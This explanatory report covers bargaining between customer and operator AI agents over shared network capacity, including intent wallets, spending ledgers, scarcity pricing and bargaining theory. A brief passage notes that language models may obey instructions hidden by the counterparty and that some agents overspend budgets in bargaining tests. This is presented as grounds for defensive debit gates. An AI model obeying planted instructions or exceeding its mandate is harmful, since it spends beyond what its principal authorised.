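# Negotiation between AI agents with different owners over shared network resources

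## Agents with different owners, and what they bargain over

When the buyer and seller of network resources both use AI agents, the agents negotiate who gets how much of a shared communications network and at what price. The buyer is a company that needs bandwidth, a short delay or computing capacity, and the seller is a network operator. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. An enterprise agent requests service for a customer company, and a network agent quotes, grants or manages capacity for an operator.

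Two proposals from June 2026 address the subject directly. *Dynamic Network-as-a-Service Life-Cycle Automation Using End-to-End Agent Negotiation* (Janz, Rahimi and Yu, 2026) describes a customer's agent and an operator's agent that continuously renegotiate a service contract. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) lays out the ways agents on one network interfere with each other. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They are individual proposals that may be replaced at any time, and they expire on 10 and 12 December 2026.

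### The terms of a deal

A request begins as an intent, a machine-readable statement of the result wanted from a network, but not how to achieve it. "These machines need a reply within 50 milliseconds" is an intent, while a list of router settings is not. The usual reference is *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022). If the two sides agree, they sign a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract that fixes measurable service levels such as a maximum delay. To meet it, the operator may create a network slice, a share of a physical network set aside and configured for one use or customer. *A Framework for Network Slices in Networks Built from IETF Technologies* (Farrel, Drake and colleagues) defines a slice by specific commitments of network resources between a set of endpoints.

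Agents bargain over quality of service as well as price. In the design of Janz, Rahimi and Yu, a service combines grades of bandwidth, latency (delay) and availability, and each can run short separately. If a region has plenty of bandwidth but very little room on its shortest routes, the operator raises the price of low latency but not of bandwidth. A customer that can tolerate a longer route then takes one and avoids the surcharge.

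A reservation value is the worst terms a party would accept. For a buyer, this is the highest price it would pay. An agent's mandate, the limits within which it may bind its principal, can differ from the principal's reservation value. For example, a firm that values a service at $130 an hour may let its agent spend no more than $100 without asking. The agent then cannot agree to $115 on its own, even though its principal would have welcomed the deal. Janz and colleagues express the mandate as an "intent wallet", a signed authorisation that specifies how much the agent may commit, for which kinds of work and in which time window.

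A commitment is a restriction an agent places on its own later choices. It can be a signed promise of capacity, which reassures the other side, or a fixed refusal to concede, which puts pressure on the other side. Both work only if the other side believes the agent cannot go back on them.

### Two firms and one path

This example of the conflict uses invented numbers. A network path has 100 units of spare capacity, and each unit sold costs the operator $1 an hour. The operator sells capacity only in blocks of 60 or 40 units, and each firm can use one block. Firm A values 60 units at $130 an hour and 40 units at $90. Firm B values 60 units at $110 and 40 units at $80. Neither firm has another supplier, so a firm without a deal gets nothing.

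The surplus of a division is what the capacity is worth to the firms that receive it, minus what it costs the operator.

| Division | Worth to A | Worth to B | Operator's cost | Surplus per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to A, 40 to B | $130 | $80 | $100 | $110 |
| 40 to A, 60 to B | $90 | $110 | $100 | $100 |
| 40 to each | $90 | $80 | $80 | $90 |
| 60 to A, none to B | $130 | $0 | $60 | $70 |

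All other sales to a single firm yield less than $70, so the best division gives 60 units to A and 40 to B. A gets the larger share because going from 40 to 60 units is worth $40 to A but only $30 to B. This $10 difference is the gap between the first two rows.

The table omits prices because they only affect how the surplus is divided. A will pay up to $130 an hour for its 60 units and the operator loses money below $60, so they are bargaining over $70 an hour. For B's 40 units, the price can be anywhere from $40 to $80. At cost, both firms would rather have 60 units than 40. Selling 60 to each would produce a surplus of $120, but it would take 120 units and the path has only 100.

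### What separate ownership changes

If one company owned both firms and the network, there would be no need to bargain. A manager would read the four values, do the sum and assign the capacity. Operators already settle conflicts inside their own networks in roughly this way. 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* (2014), a specification from the partnership that writes mobile-network standards, covers functions that tune a network's settings automatically. Two such functions may push the same setting in opposite directions. The operator can rank the functions, attach weights to their targets, or temporarily forbid further changes to a setting. If a lower layer of management cannot resolve a conflict, the decision passes to a higher layer.

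Newer agents work under the same arrangement. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the NGMN Alliance, a group of mobile operators, describes scenarios in which all the agents work for one operator. An agent for the radio network and an agent for the core network may attribute the same fault to different causes, and a supervising agent then compares their findings and picks the remedy.

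An example in the negotiation draft shows the limits of this kind of authority. Janz and colleagues imagine a trading firm whose traffic first crosses a private access line and then the operator's shared core. When the private line fills up, the firm can decide alone to protect its order traffic and cut a running backup to the lowest grade. When the shared core fills up, the firm is competing with the operator's other customers. It cannot demote their backups, so it can only respond to the price.

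Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, attribute the difference to who designs the agents. A single designer who finds a behaviour that is good for the whole system can build it into every agent. With several designers, nobody can do this, and the most anyone can do is set rules under which selfish agents find the behaviour worthwhile. Their example is computers at AT&T and MCI that balance message traffic between the two companies, each for its own company's benefit. The two companies share no overall measure of success. An economist would care about the $110 in the two-firm case, but neither firm's agent has any reason to.

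They caution that an outside observer may not be able to tell the two situations apart, because one owner can make its own agents compete, and agents with different owners will share information when it benefits them. Separate ownership removes the guarantee that agents will help each other, but it does not make them hostile.

It also makes values private. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* compares this to two cars meeting at an intersection. Each driver can tell from the other car's lane where it is going, but not how much getting there matters to the other driver. Similarly, an operator can see that A has asked for 60 units, but not that they are worth $130 to A. A has good reason to keep that figure private, because an operator that knew it could charge $129.

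Because the firms' values are private, a firm can misreport them. Suppose the operator charges only its cost and chooses the division with the highest surplus according to the values the firms report. If both firms report honestly, B receives 40 units, pays $40 and gains $40. Now suppose B claims that 60 units are worth $125 to it. The reported surplus from giving B 60 units rises from $100 to $115, which exceeds the $110 from giving it 40, so B receives 60 units for $60. Those units are actually worth $110 to B, so it now gains $50. By lying, B has gained an extra $10, but A has lost $20, so the total surplus has fallen by $10. If A exaggerates too, the operator can learn very little from the reports. Other ways of setting prices, such as auctions, change how much a firm can gain by lying.

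How often lying pays depends on the structure of the problem, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked out part of the answer for agents that divide up jobs such as deliveries. Where doing two sets of jobs together never takes more work than doing them apart, an agent can often gain by inventing a job it does not have. Under a stricter condition, in which an extra job never adds more work to a longer list than to a shorter one, they proved that no lie helps, provided a lottery gives all the jobs to one agent or the other. The proof does not cover the path with 100 units, because it assumes that agents' work never gets in each other's way and that common resources do not run out, while capacity on a path can. The path belongs with the wider class of problems in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's second paper, where one agent's action can deprive another. Of the two procedures they tested there for agents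 with private values, the stricter was more stable and the more tolerant was more efficient.

Finally, agents with one owner can write to a common record of who has promised what, but agents with different owners each keep their own record and have commercial reasons not to share it. Janz and colleagues warn that the data an operator gathers in negotiation, such as how a customer reacts to price, is sensitive. So A's agent may hold a promise of 60 units and B's agent another promise of 60, and each promise looks sound to the firm that holds it.

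No one has authority over both sides, but an operator has full authority over its own management domain, the part of a network under one management authority. The domain holds the authoritative state and enforces its policies. The operator can reject any order that does not fit, but it cannot instruct A's agent to reveal a value or settle for 40 units.

### Where the ideas come from

Much of this work builds on a bidding procedure designed for agents that had no reason to hide information from each other. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how many computers can share out the parts of one problem without a central controller. A computer with a task to hand out announces the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Each idle computer ranks the announcements it has received and bids on the one that suits it best. The announcer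 awards the contract to one bidder, which may split the task and announce the pieces in turn.

Smith demonstrated the procedure on a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicle traffic. The computers shared no memory, a difficulty that arose before agents had separate owners. The managers, which assigned the work, favored sensors spread over the whole area, while the sensors favored the nearest manager. But a sensor had no incentive to misreport its position or equipment, because every machine was working on the same map.

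Researchers dropped that assumption during the 1980s. An account of the early work at Hebrew University traces the shift to a 1985 paper by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth. They coined the term "benevolent agents" for the components of earlier systems, which were assumed to share a common interest, and turned to self-interested agents. By 2001, the field had a settled vocabulary. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) defines negotiation as the process by which agents come to a mutually acceptable agreement, and divides its study into the rules of the exchange, the issues under discussion and the reasoning each agent uses. It also explains why counter-offers matter. An agent that receives only a rejection learns neither what was wrong with its proposal nor how far off it was, so it has to keep guessing. The paper concludes that no single technique is best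 in every setting.

Telecoms engineers came to the problem through self-organising networks. 3GPP's record for its general specification on these networks, *Telecommunication management; Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements*, shows that it was first planned for Release 8 of the 3GPP standards. Janz and colleagues, in the conflict draft, date standardised coordination between competing functions to Release 10. Those functions followed fixed algorithms and were controlled by one operator. Language models have since made it plausible for an agent to read a request in ordinary words, weigh a counter-offer and explain its choice, which has brought the two lines of work together.

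### What is running in late 2026

Telecoms companies already use many agents inside their own businesses. Cameron's *Agentic AI in telecoms* reports more than 400 at AT&T and more than 2,000 internal ones at SK Telecom. Cameron also reviewed 64 announcements and demonstrations from MWC 2026, the industry's trade show, and found live uses in network operations, customer operations and services. Networks made up a larger share of the trials and emerging technologies.

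Automation of control over the network itself is moving more slowly. *Operators will progress from GenAI-based agents to agentic AI systems* (Okeleke, December 2025) still described agents that react to human prompts, with more independent systems "on the horizon". By August 2026, NGMN Alliance placed most operators at level 2 or 3 on the industry's scale of autonomy, where software automates tasks within separate parts of the network and people approve the important decisions. Operators hope to reach level 4 over the next few years, with little human intervention even across those parts. *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026), from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, finds existing agent software weak in the areas that would matter between companies, including large-scale coordination, reliability and working across different vendors' equipment.

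All of that concerns agents with one owner. Janz and colleagues describe how customers currently order from operators. A person still fills in a form on a portal, the order passes through a queue of tickets, and the result arrives in days or weeks, with no live counter-offer from the operator.

In a proof of concept demonstrated in Copenhagen in June 2026, only the seller had an AI agent to negotiate for it. TM Forum's *Autonomy breaks without coordination* describes the project. A business customer asks in plain language for, say, a slice to control 20 robots in Stockholm with a delay under 50 milliseconds. The operator's systems check the request against existing commitments. If they can't meet it in full, they work out alternatives, which an AI interface presents to the customer.

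Two-sided negotiation between an enterprise agent and a network agent is still a proposal. Janz and colleagues call their architecture a research direction, not an engineering specification. They argue that it needs no new protocols because published standards already cover the necessary functions, including quotes, orders and agreements. But they concede that some of the parts it depends on most, the protocols agents use to communicate and the signed credentials that carry a mandate, are not yet settled.

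## Setting an agent's limits and taking a request through to a live service

In the negotiation draft by Janz and colleagues, a request passes through three domains. It starts in the enterprise domain, which consists of the customer company's systems. The operator runs the other two. Its business support system (BSS), the software for customers, prices and contracts, acts as a broker. Its operations support system (OSS), the software that controls the network, delivers what the broker has sold. The agents work in a layer on top of the operator's existing software, and Janz and colleagues want the network to be able to run without that layer.

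Seven agents share the work. The two on the customer's side together do the job of an enterprise agent, and the operator's five do the job of a network agent.

| Domain | Agent | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Requirement agent | Turns measurements from the company's applications into an intent |
| Enterprise | Policy agent | Holds the intent wallet, attaches it to each intent, debits it and decides on offers |
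| BSS | Policy agent | Checks the wallet |
| BSS | Negotiation agent | Quotes prices, signs agreements, issues orders and runs renegotiation |
| OSS | Negotiation agent | Validates the order |
| OSS | Planning agent | Sets up the service across the different parts of the network |
| OSS | Assurance agent | Monitors the service and forecasts breaches |

The paper gives this division as an example. Its firmer requirement is that one identifiable agent be responsible for each action that changes anything, so that an auditor can trace a bad order to its source.

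Suppose firm A's applications need more capacity. A's requirement agent states the need as an intent, and its policy agent attaches the intent wallet, the signed authorisation that carries A's mandate. The BSS policy agent checks the wallet. If the wallet is valid, the BSS negotiation agent queries the OSS to find out what capacity is free and how scarce it is, then returns a quote. A's policy agent picks an option within its budget and debits the wallet. The BSS negotiation agent signs the agreement and issues an order, the OSS sets up the service and records it in an inventory, and the assurance agent starts monitoring it. Each step is expected to take seconds.

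A's agent debits the wallet before the operator signs, and the paper describes no way to return the money if the operator fails to sign or cannot set up the service. It also does not specify whether the operator holds the quoted capacity for A while A's agent decides.

### What goes into the wallet

The intent wallet is a verifiable credential, a digital document whose signature lets a recipient confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it. It names the agent and sets a spending limit, the kinds of work allowed, a time window and a minimum service level. A's wallet might allow its agent to spend up to $100 an hour on order traffic, with a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds, until Friday evening. Another wallet could set a much lower spending limit for backups. In one of the draft's examples, a trading firm raises the limit for its most valuable traffic for one volatile day.

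Before preparing a quote, the operator checks that the wallet's signature is valid, that the wallet has not expired or been revoked by the customer, that it names the agent presenting it, and that the request fits its terms. Quoting takes computing effort, so checking first keeps the operator from wasting it on unauthorised requests.

A valid signature is not enough to control spending, because a copy of a signed document is as valid as the original. Suppose A's agent has already agreed to pay $72 an hour and someone submits the same wallet with a second order for $72. Each order is below the $100 ceiling, but together they come to $144. Janz and colleagues therefore require a cumulative ledger of everything the agent has committed under the wallet. The ledger shows only $28 remaining, so the second debit fails. The same check must also apply when the operator reissues an agreement or when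 one agreement splits into two.

The draft leaves whoever builds the system to decide where to keep the ledger and whether the ceiling is an hourly rate or a total. A's policy agent debits the ledger, but a ledger held by one operator would miss whatever A buys from another, so A needs at least one complete copy of its own. If a service costs $72 an hour, a ceiling of $100 an hour lets it run all week, but a ceiling of $100 in total stops it in the second hour. Payment systems already make this distinction. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, from Google's Agent Payments Protocol for purchases by AI agents, has one constraint for the range of an amount and another for a total budget, as well as conditions on reusing the mandate. The examples below treat A's ceiling as an hourly rate.

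### Why the language model only advises

A language model in this design can recommend a deal but cannot make one. If it recommends that A accept an offer, the software must still issue a typed call, which is a request to a named function, such as "debit" or "sign", with inputs in a fixed format. Fixed checks then test the request. If the model recommends a $108 offer when the wallet holds only $100, the debit fails. Other checks remove options for which there is no capacity and block changes that would take the service below its guaranteed level.

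That leaves the model with the choices fixed rules handle badly. It explains quotes, chooses among options that have passed the checks, and accepts or rejects counter-offers based on what the traffic is for. If no model is available, rules make these choices too and the system keeps running.

The paper's reasons are familiar weaknesses of language models: they invent facts, misjudge their own certainty and may obey instructions hidden in their input. Hidden instructions matter especially in a negotiation because the other side writes part of the input. Some language-model agents also overspend their budgets in bargaining tests, and a debit gate prevents this whatever the cause.

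*Applicability of A2A to the Network Management* (Lopez, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft from several operators and equipment makers, warns that a request in free text can be ambiguous or omit a condition, and that the resulting error could cause a large outage. It proposes that agents exchange data structured in YANG, the IETF's language for describing network settings and services. Plain text can accompany the data. In the draft's example, one agent asks another in English to diagnose a failing optical service and attaches a record with the incident number, priority and time.

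Structured data and fixed checks can make a request clear and keep it within budget, but they cannot establish that it is what the principal wanted. If A's requirement agent misreads its measurements and asks for 60 units when 40 would do, the resulting $90 order passes every check. The risk grows as a request moves between agents. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* that each extra step creates openings for tampering, evasion of constraints and drift from the original meaning.

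Every typed call also publishes an event, and together these events form a record that an auditor can replay. The auditor could use it to confirm that a wallet was valid and that the debit was within the ceiling, but not to judge whether the forecast behind a surcharge was any good. Janz and colleagues list how to use such a record to prove that a disputed change was correct as an open question.

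They recommend human review of decisions with significant operational consequences, but the renegotiation they describe involves no human. An operator would have to decide which renegotiations are significant enough to pause for review. The industry is moving towards tighter limits. *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reported in September that TM Forum was urging operators to restrict agents' authority and verify their actions.

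### Pricing by scarcity

The wallet determines how much A's agent can spend, and the operator's pricing determines how much capacity that buys. The pricing scheme draws on *ZSM Framework for NaaS* (2026), a report by ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, on selling network services on demand (network-as-a-service). Customers who cannot see which resources their service uses cannot economise on them and have no reason to try. Operators could ration capacity with quotas, but ETSI expects most to use prices, and suggests that scarce resources might cost more than plentiful ones. It measures scarcity as the share of a resource already in use.

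Janz and colleagues give a procedure for this. The operator forecasts the load on each path and assigns it to a scarcity band. It sells a lightly used path at the base price. As the load rises, it adds a modest surcharge and then a steep one, and when a grade of service is nearly exhausted, it stops selling that grade until there is room again. It does this separately for bandwidth, latency and availability. The draft doesn't specify the thresholds for the bands or the sizes of the surcharges.

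The two-firm example shows how such prices interact with a ceiling. Suppose the base price is $1 a unit, equal to the operator's cost, and A's wallet has a ceiling of $100 an hour. A still values 60 units at $130 and 40 units at $90.

| Price, as a multiple of the base | Cost of 60 units | A's gain from 60 | Cost of 40 units | A's gain from 40 | What the ceiling allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
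| 1.5 | $90 | $40 | $60 | $30 | Either |
| 1.8 | $108 | $22 | $72 | $18 | 40 units only |
| 2.4 | $144 | −$14 | $96 | −$6 | 40 units only |

At 1.5 times the base price, A's agent buys 60 units for $90. At 1.8 times, 60 units would cost $108, and the debit gate blocks the purchase even though A would still gain $22. The agent buys 40 units for $72 instead and A gains $18, so the ceiling costs A $4 an hour.

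The operator loses more than A does. It would have made $48 on the larger sale, after costs of $60, but makes $32 on the smaller one. Firm B does best with 40 units at the same price. The ceiling has therefore moved the two firms from the best division to 40 units each, reducing the surplus from $110 an hour to $90. The remaining 20 units go unused even though the operator is charging a surcharge for scarcity.

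The ceiling causes this kind of loss, up to $6.67 an hour for A, only when the price is between about 1.67 and 2 times the base price. At the lower end of that range, 60 units cost $100 and the ceiling begins to block them. Above twice the base price, A would choose 40 units anyway, because the extra 20 would cost more than the $40 they are worth to A.

At 2.4 times the base price, the ceiling fails in the opposite way, letting A's agent buy 40 units for $96 when they are worth only $90 to A. The wallet limits spending but contains no estimate of what the capacity is worth, so the model or a separate rule has to reject the deal. A's principal could avoid both errors by setting one ceiling of $130 for 60 units and another of $90 for 40, but this would reveal its exact reservation values in a document it sends to the seller.

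A less revealing precaution is to involve a person when an offer narrowly exceeds the ceiling. In the draft, agents call on a human only when they cannot proceed. At 1.8 times the base price, A's agent can proceed by buying 40 units, so nobody asks A's principal whether it would pay the extra $8. Referring any offer within 10% of the ceiling to a person would cover this case.

The agents can also agree to wait for a lower price. In an example from Janz and colleagues, an operator runs an ordinary internet network, with no guarantees about delay, alongside an optical network with predictable performance. A congestion surcharge pushes the price of the optical service above the customer's ceiling. The agents agree to start the work on the ordinary network and move it to the optical one when the surcharge is forecast to end.

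### Changing a live agreement

The agents can renegotiate a signed agreement while traffic is flowing, whereas most contracts stay fixed until they expire. Janz and colleagues consider this the most distinctive feature of their design. They argue that demand and scarcity tend to rise together. For example, when markets turn volatile, a trading firm needs more from the network just as network resources become scarcer and more expensive.

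Renegotiation starts when the assurance agent forecasts that a service will miss its guaranteed level. The BSS negotiation agent then proposes a step up to a better grade for traffic that must keep its service level, or a step down for traffic where cost matters more. A's policy agent checks the proposal against the wallet and the minimum service level, and the model accepts or rejects it. When the shortage ends, the operator offers to return the service to its cheapest suitable grade.

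The operator changes the existing service in place if it can. Otherwise, it builds a replacement and moves the traffic to it before removing the original. It could also test the change first on a digital twin, a simulation of the live network.

The trading firm in the draft uses both strategies. A shock in the energy and metals markets triggers a computation at two sites connected over the operator's shared core. The firm pays to keep its risk-tracking data on the shortest route. A second flow, which synchronizes blocks of data between the sites, can tolerate delay, so it moves to a longer, cheaper route at a quieter time.

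In a later episode, another customer's traffic congests a path that carries the firm's orders, and the operator forecasts a breach of the agreed maximum delay. The agents move the orders to a different path and raise their grade, then lower it when the congestion clears. Every renegotiation includes a wallet check, so the firm may be paying extra for a maximum delay it had already bought. The paper does not specify who bears the cost. If the operator can charge customers for preventing its own breaches, it has less reason to maintain spare capacity, and it also produces the forecasts that trigger the charge. A careful customer would insist on a term making the operator pay for any upgrade needed to meet the original agreement, though the term's value would depend on the agreement's legal force.

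The ledger also needs a rule for replaced agreements. Suppose A holds 40 units for $72, the price falls to 1.5 times the base, and the operator offers to replace that agreement with one for 60 units at $90. If the ledger counts both agreements, it records $162 of spending and the gate refuses a good offer. If it resets whenever the operator reissues an agreement, an attacker can spend the same $100 repeatedly. The ledger should add only the $18 difference. It could calculate this from the identifier that links each reissued agreement to the original, although the paper describes that link only as an aid to auditing.

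Frequent renegotiation can also make a service unstable. If the forecast stays near the boundary between two scarcity bands, the price may alternate between 1.5 and 1.8 times the base, and A's agent would switch between 60 and 40 units in response. The draft recommends protections against this, such as a single-flight gate and a cooling-down period. The gate prevents duplicate offers by allowing only one open renegotiation of an agreement at a time. A new round could still begin as soon as the last one closed, so the cooling-down period adds a wait between rounds.

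A longer wait makes the service steadier but slower to respond. With a five-minute cooling-down period, a service threatened again just after a change could miss its guaranteed level for most of that time. The draft doesn't suggest a length. Order traffic probably needs a shorter wait than backups do, or an exception when a breach is forecast. Neither device addresses the swings caused by many agents reacting to the same price at once, because each applies to a single agreement.

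### Keeping the ceiling from the seller

A's ceiling protects it from its own agent's mistakes, but it may also weaken A's position against the operator. Every intent includes the wallet, which the operator checks before naming a price. If the operator can read the amount, it knows how much A's agent can pay. Janz and colleagues describe the wallet as an expression of the customer's willingness to pay. They require controls on who may receive the data an operator gathers about its customers, but they do not discuss hiding the ceiling from the operator.

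At 1.5 times the base price, A should pay $90 for 60 units. An operator that has seen the wallet could quote $100, the ceiling in A's mandate, which would reduce A's gain from $40 to $30. If the ceiling were $130, A's reservation value, the operator could take the entire gain. A ceiling well below the reservation value therefore helps A in bargaining, but it costs A $4 when the price reaches 1.8 times the base.

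Reading A's ceiling helps the operator only if it can charge customers individually, rather than charging everyone in a scarcity band the same price. ETSI includes "fully individualized and even dynamic pricing" among an operator's options, and Janz and colleagues list per-consumer pricing as part of the economic model they adopt. A customer should therefore assume that the operator will use any ceiling it can see when setting a quote.

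The simplest protection is to have the operator sign a quote first and A present its wallet only when accepting it. The operator would then lose its early check and put effort into quotes for agents with no authority to buy. To keep most of that check, A could first show who issued the wallet, that it is still valid and which workloads it covers, but withhold the amount.

Payment companies have built tools for withholding information in this way. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a scheme for agent purchases that uses selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed document reveal only some of its contents. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for online authentication, no single participant sees the full record. The project's own description, also titled *Verifiable Intent*, lists an amount range among the constraints a user can set. It also describes a chain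 of signed credentials that runs from the credential provider to the user and then to the agent.

Selective disclosure alone does not solve the operator's problem, because the operator can verify a ceiling only if the ceiling is disclosed. In a card payment, the bank that issued the card can do the checking for the merchant, but the negotiation draft has no equivalent of the bank. A could appoint one, such as a service that holds A's ledger and tells the operator only whether the service has approved a particular price.

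AP2 offers a model for that approval. When no human is present, the agent works within constraints the user approved in advance. A hash, a short code computed from the purchase's details, ties the payment mandate to one purchase. For a network service, A's approval would cover only 60 units at $90, and the operator would not need to know that A's agent could have gone to $100. This works if a service under A's control signs the approval. If the negotiating agent alone signs it, the operator still has to establish that the agent had the authority.

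A range proof would show that A can afford a quote without revealing A's spending ceiling. A's principal puts the ceiling into the wallet in a sealed form that still permits arithmetic. If the operator quotes $90, it subtracts $90 from the sealed number, and A's agent proves that the result is not negative. With a ceiling of $100, the result is $10, so the proof succeeds. The operator learns that A can afford $90 but not how much would be left. For a quote of $108, the result is −$8, and the agent cannot produce a valid proof.

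This method needs some care to work safely:

- The proof must cover the balance in the ledger. An agent with a $100 ceiling that has already committed $72 can afford only $28 more.
- The agent should give a proof only for a quote it is ready to accept. An operator that could demand proofs for $95, $98 and $101 in turn would soon find the ceiling.
- The seal must include a random element. An operator could otherwise seal every amount up to $1,000 in the same way and look for a match. AP2 guards its purchase hashes against this kind of guessing by requiring a signature method that is not deterministic.

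Even if an agent's limit is perfectly sealed, the operator can learn about it through ordinary bargaining. If A's agent accepts 60 units at $90 and refuses them at $108, the operator can guess that the agent's limit lies between the two. It might next quote $99, which the agent accepts, and then $103.50, which the agent refuses, narrowing the range from $18 to $4.50. The operator cannot be certain, because A may have refused for other reasons, but its estimate improves with every deal. ETSI expects operators to compile records of this kind, including which prices each customer accepted or refused and when. It recommends generic labels in place of customers' names, but an operator can still follow one customer's behaviour if the label stays the same.

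Resellers make the problem harder. ETSI describes requests that pass through several companies before reaching the one that runs the network. Suppose A buys through a reseller that adds 10%. A wholesale price of $90 for 60 units becomes $99, which is within A's $100 ceiling, but a wholesale price of $95 becomes $104.50, which exceeds it. If the reseller forwards A's wallet, the network's owner can see that A will pay $100 and can raise its own price until the reseller's margin disappears. Janz and colleagues leave open how spending authority should work across several operators in a row. It is probably safest for each company to issue its own wallet to the next and keep its customer's wallet private.

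### What remains untested and unfinished

Janz and colleagues do not report a trial of their design. They give no data on how long negotiations take or how often the checks catch a model's errors, and they do not compare the design with the ordering systems that operators use today. Their examples from trading and optical networks only illustrate how it would work.

The closest thing to a test involved a different system. In June 2026, a group of operators and vendors demonstrated the project behind TM Forum's *Agent fabric* at an industry event in Copenhagen. Agents and software from seven vendors worked together on network faults, complaints about broken SLAs and setting up services for business customers. TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* adds that the team has released working parts of the system as open-source code. The demonstrations are evidence that agents from different suppliers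 can exchange tasks. The protocol has a message type for negotiation, but none of the three demonstrations is described as a customer's agent bargaining with an operator's agent over price.

Most of the draft's unfinished standards are for sending messages and spending authority between companies, although the World Wide Web Consortium has published the general format for verifiable credentials.

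Agents in the draft communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a general protocol under the Linux Foundation, and TM Forum's telecoms version of it. TelecomLead's *Huawei to Open Source A2A-T Agent-to-Agent Protocol at MWC 2026* (2026) dates the beta release of the telecoms version to 6 February 2026. In June, the telecoms version was still going through TM Forum's process. Janz and colleagues mark both it and the IETF document on digital twins as work in progress.

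The telecoms version exists because A2A covers only part of what negotiators need. According to the slides for the proposal by Lopez and colleagues, also titled *Applicability of A2A to the Network Management*, A2A defines how agents communicate but not how they agree on what their terms mean. If A's agent asks for "premium latency", both sides need the same definition before a price means anything. TM Forum's *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents* says operators have moved from debating whether such protocols are useful to debating how to standardise, secure and integrate them.

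Earlier work has also had difficulty with interactions between companies. *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a draft that expired in April 2026, proposed verifiable credentials for agents on an operator's network but excluded communication between agents registered in different network domains. Lopez and colleagues include agents from two providers that negotiate bandwidth directly, but they describe the arrangement in only a paragraph and set no rules for the bargaining.

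The wallet also needs more specification than the draft acknowledges. The general credential format covers how to package and sign a claim, but an operator must also know whether "$100" is an hourly rate or a total and which traffic counts as "revenue-critical". Janz and colleagues list no published standard for the ledger, though two companies that use it to prevent double spending would have to agree on what it records, who can update it and how to correct a mistake.

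## Choosing how prices and shares are settled

Once the operator has confirmed that A's agent has the authority to buy, the two sides still have to settle on a price. If the path is nearly full, they also need a way to decide which firm gets the larger block. Leaving aside arbitration and fixed priorities, there are four common procedures.

| Procedure | What the parties need to know | Speed | Who can manipulate it |
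|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price: the operator names a price and each firm buys what it likes | The operator needs a good estimate of demand; each firm needs only its own values | One step | The operator, by withholding capacity to raise the price; a large buyer, by delaying purchases to lower it |
| Alternating offers: buyer and seller take turns proposing a price | Each side needs an idea of the other's limit and patience | One round or many | Either side, by pretending to have a tighter limit or more time |
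| Call for bids: a buyer describes what it needs and sellers compete | Each seller needs its own costs and a guess at its rivals' bids | One round, after a deadline | Sellers, by padding their bids or colluding |
| Auction: buyers report what each block is worth and a formula sets shares and payments | Each buyer has to value every block it might receive | One round, plus computing time | Colluding buyers, an operator that invents bids and, under some formulas, any single buyer |

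The negotiation draft by Janz and colleagues mixes the first two, because the customer's agent can answer a quoted price with a counter-offer.

### Posted prices

Posted prices require the least from the firms, since neither has to report what the capacity is worth to it. In the two-firm example, each of the 20 extra units in the larger block is worth $2 to A and $1.50 to B. At any price between the two, A buys 60 units and B buys 40, so the capacity goes where it is worth most.

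The operator's difficulty is finding that range. The table ignores A's $100 spending ceiling, which would narrow the range to between $1.50 and $1.67.

| Price per unit | A wants | B wants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | 60 units | 60 units | Too little capacity; if B orders first, the surplus is $100 |
| $1.80 | 60 units | 40 units | The best division, with a surplus of $110 |
| $2.10 | 40 units | Nothing | 60 units go unused and the surplus is $50 |

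With these values, the operator's own interest leads it to a price inside the range, because it earns the most by charging just under $2. That is partly luck. If B needed only 40 units and valued them at $50, the operator would have to cut its price to $1.25 to sell to B, and would earn $25 in total. It could earn almost $60 by selling only to A at just under $2, but B would then go without capacity that is worth more to B than it costs to provide.

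### Two parties and one price

Now suppose A is the only customer and wants 60 units. Any price between the operator's cost of $60 and A's limit of $130 leaves both sides better off. Within this range, called the zone of agreement, A wants a lower price and the operator wants a higher one.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out what two rational bargainers should expect. He required that no other available deal would make both of them better off, and that two bargainers in identical positions would gain equally. The result must not depend on the units used to measure each side's satisfaction. Removing deals the bargainers would not have chosen must not change which deal they choose.

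The only rule that meets all of these conditions is to pick the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. At $95, A and the operator each gain $35, and the product is 1,225. At $80 or $110, one gains $50 and the other $20, so the product is 1,000. When both sides simply want money, as here, the rule always gives them equal profits.

Nash's rule gives an outcome but no procedure for reaching it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) supplied one. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player accepts the proposal or rejects it, and bargaining continues after a rejection. The players have a reason to agree because delay leaves them worse off.

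Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides. The operator proposes first and offers A just enough to accept. If A refuses, A becomes the proposer and can get the same share the operator would get now, but worth 10% less because of the delay. The operator must therefore offer A 90% of what it keeps. Of the $70 at stake, it keeps $36.84 and leaves A $33.16, so it proposes a price of $96.84 and A accepts immediately. In general, the first proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, where δ is the fraction of a deal's value that survives one round of delay. If each round reduces the value by only 1%, the price is $95.18.

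The outcome approaches Nash's solution as the loss from delay shrinks towards zero. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed this both for bargainers who dislike waiting and for bargainers who fear that the talks will break down.

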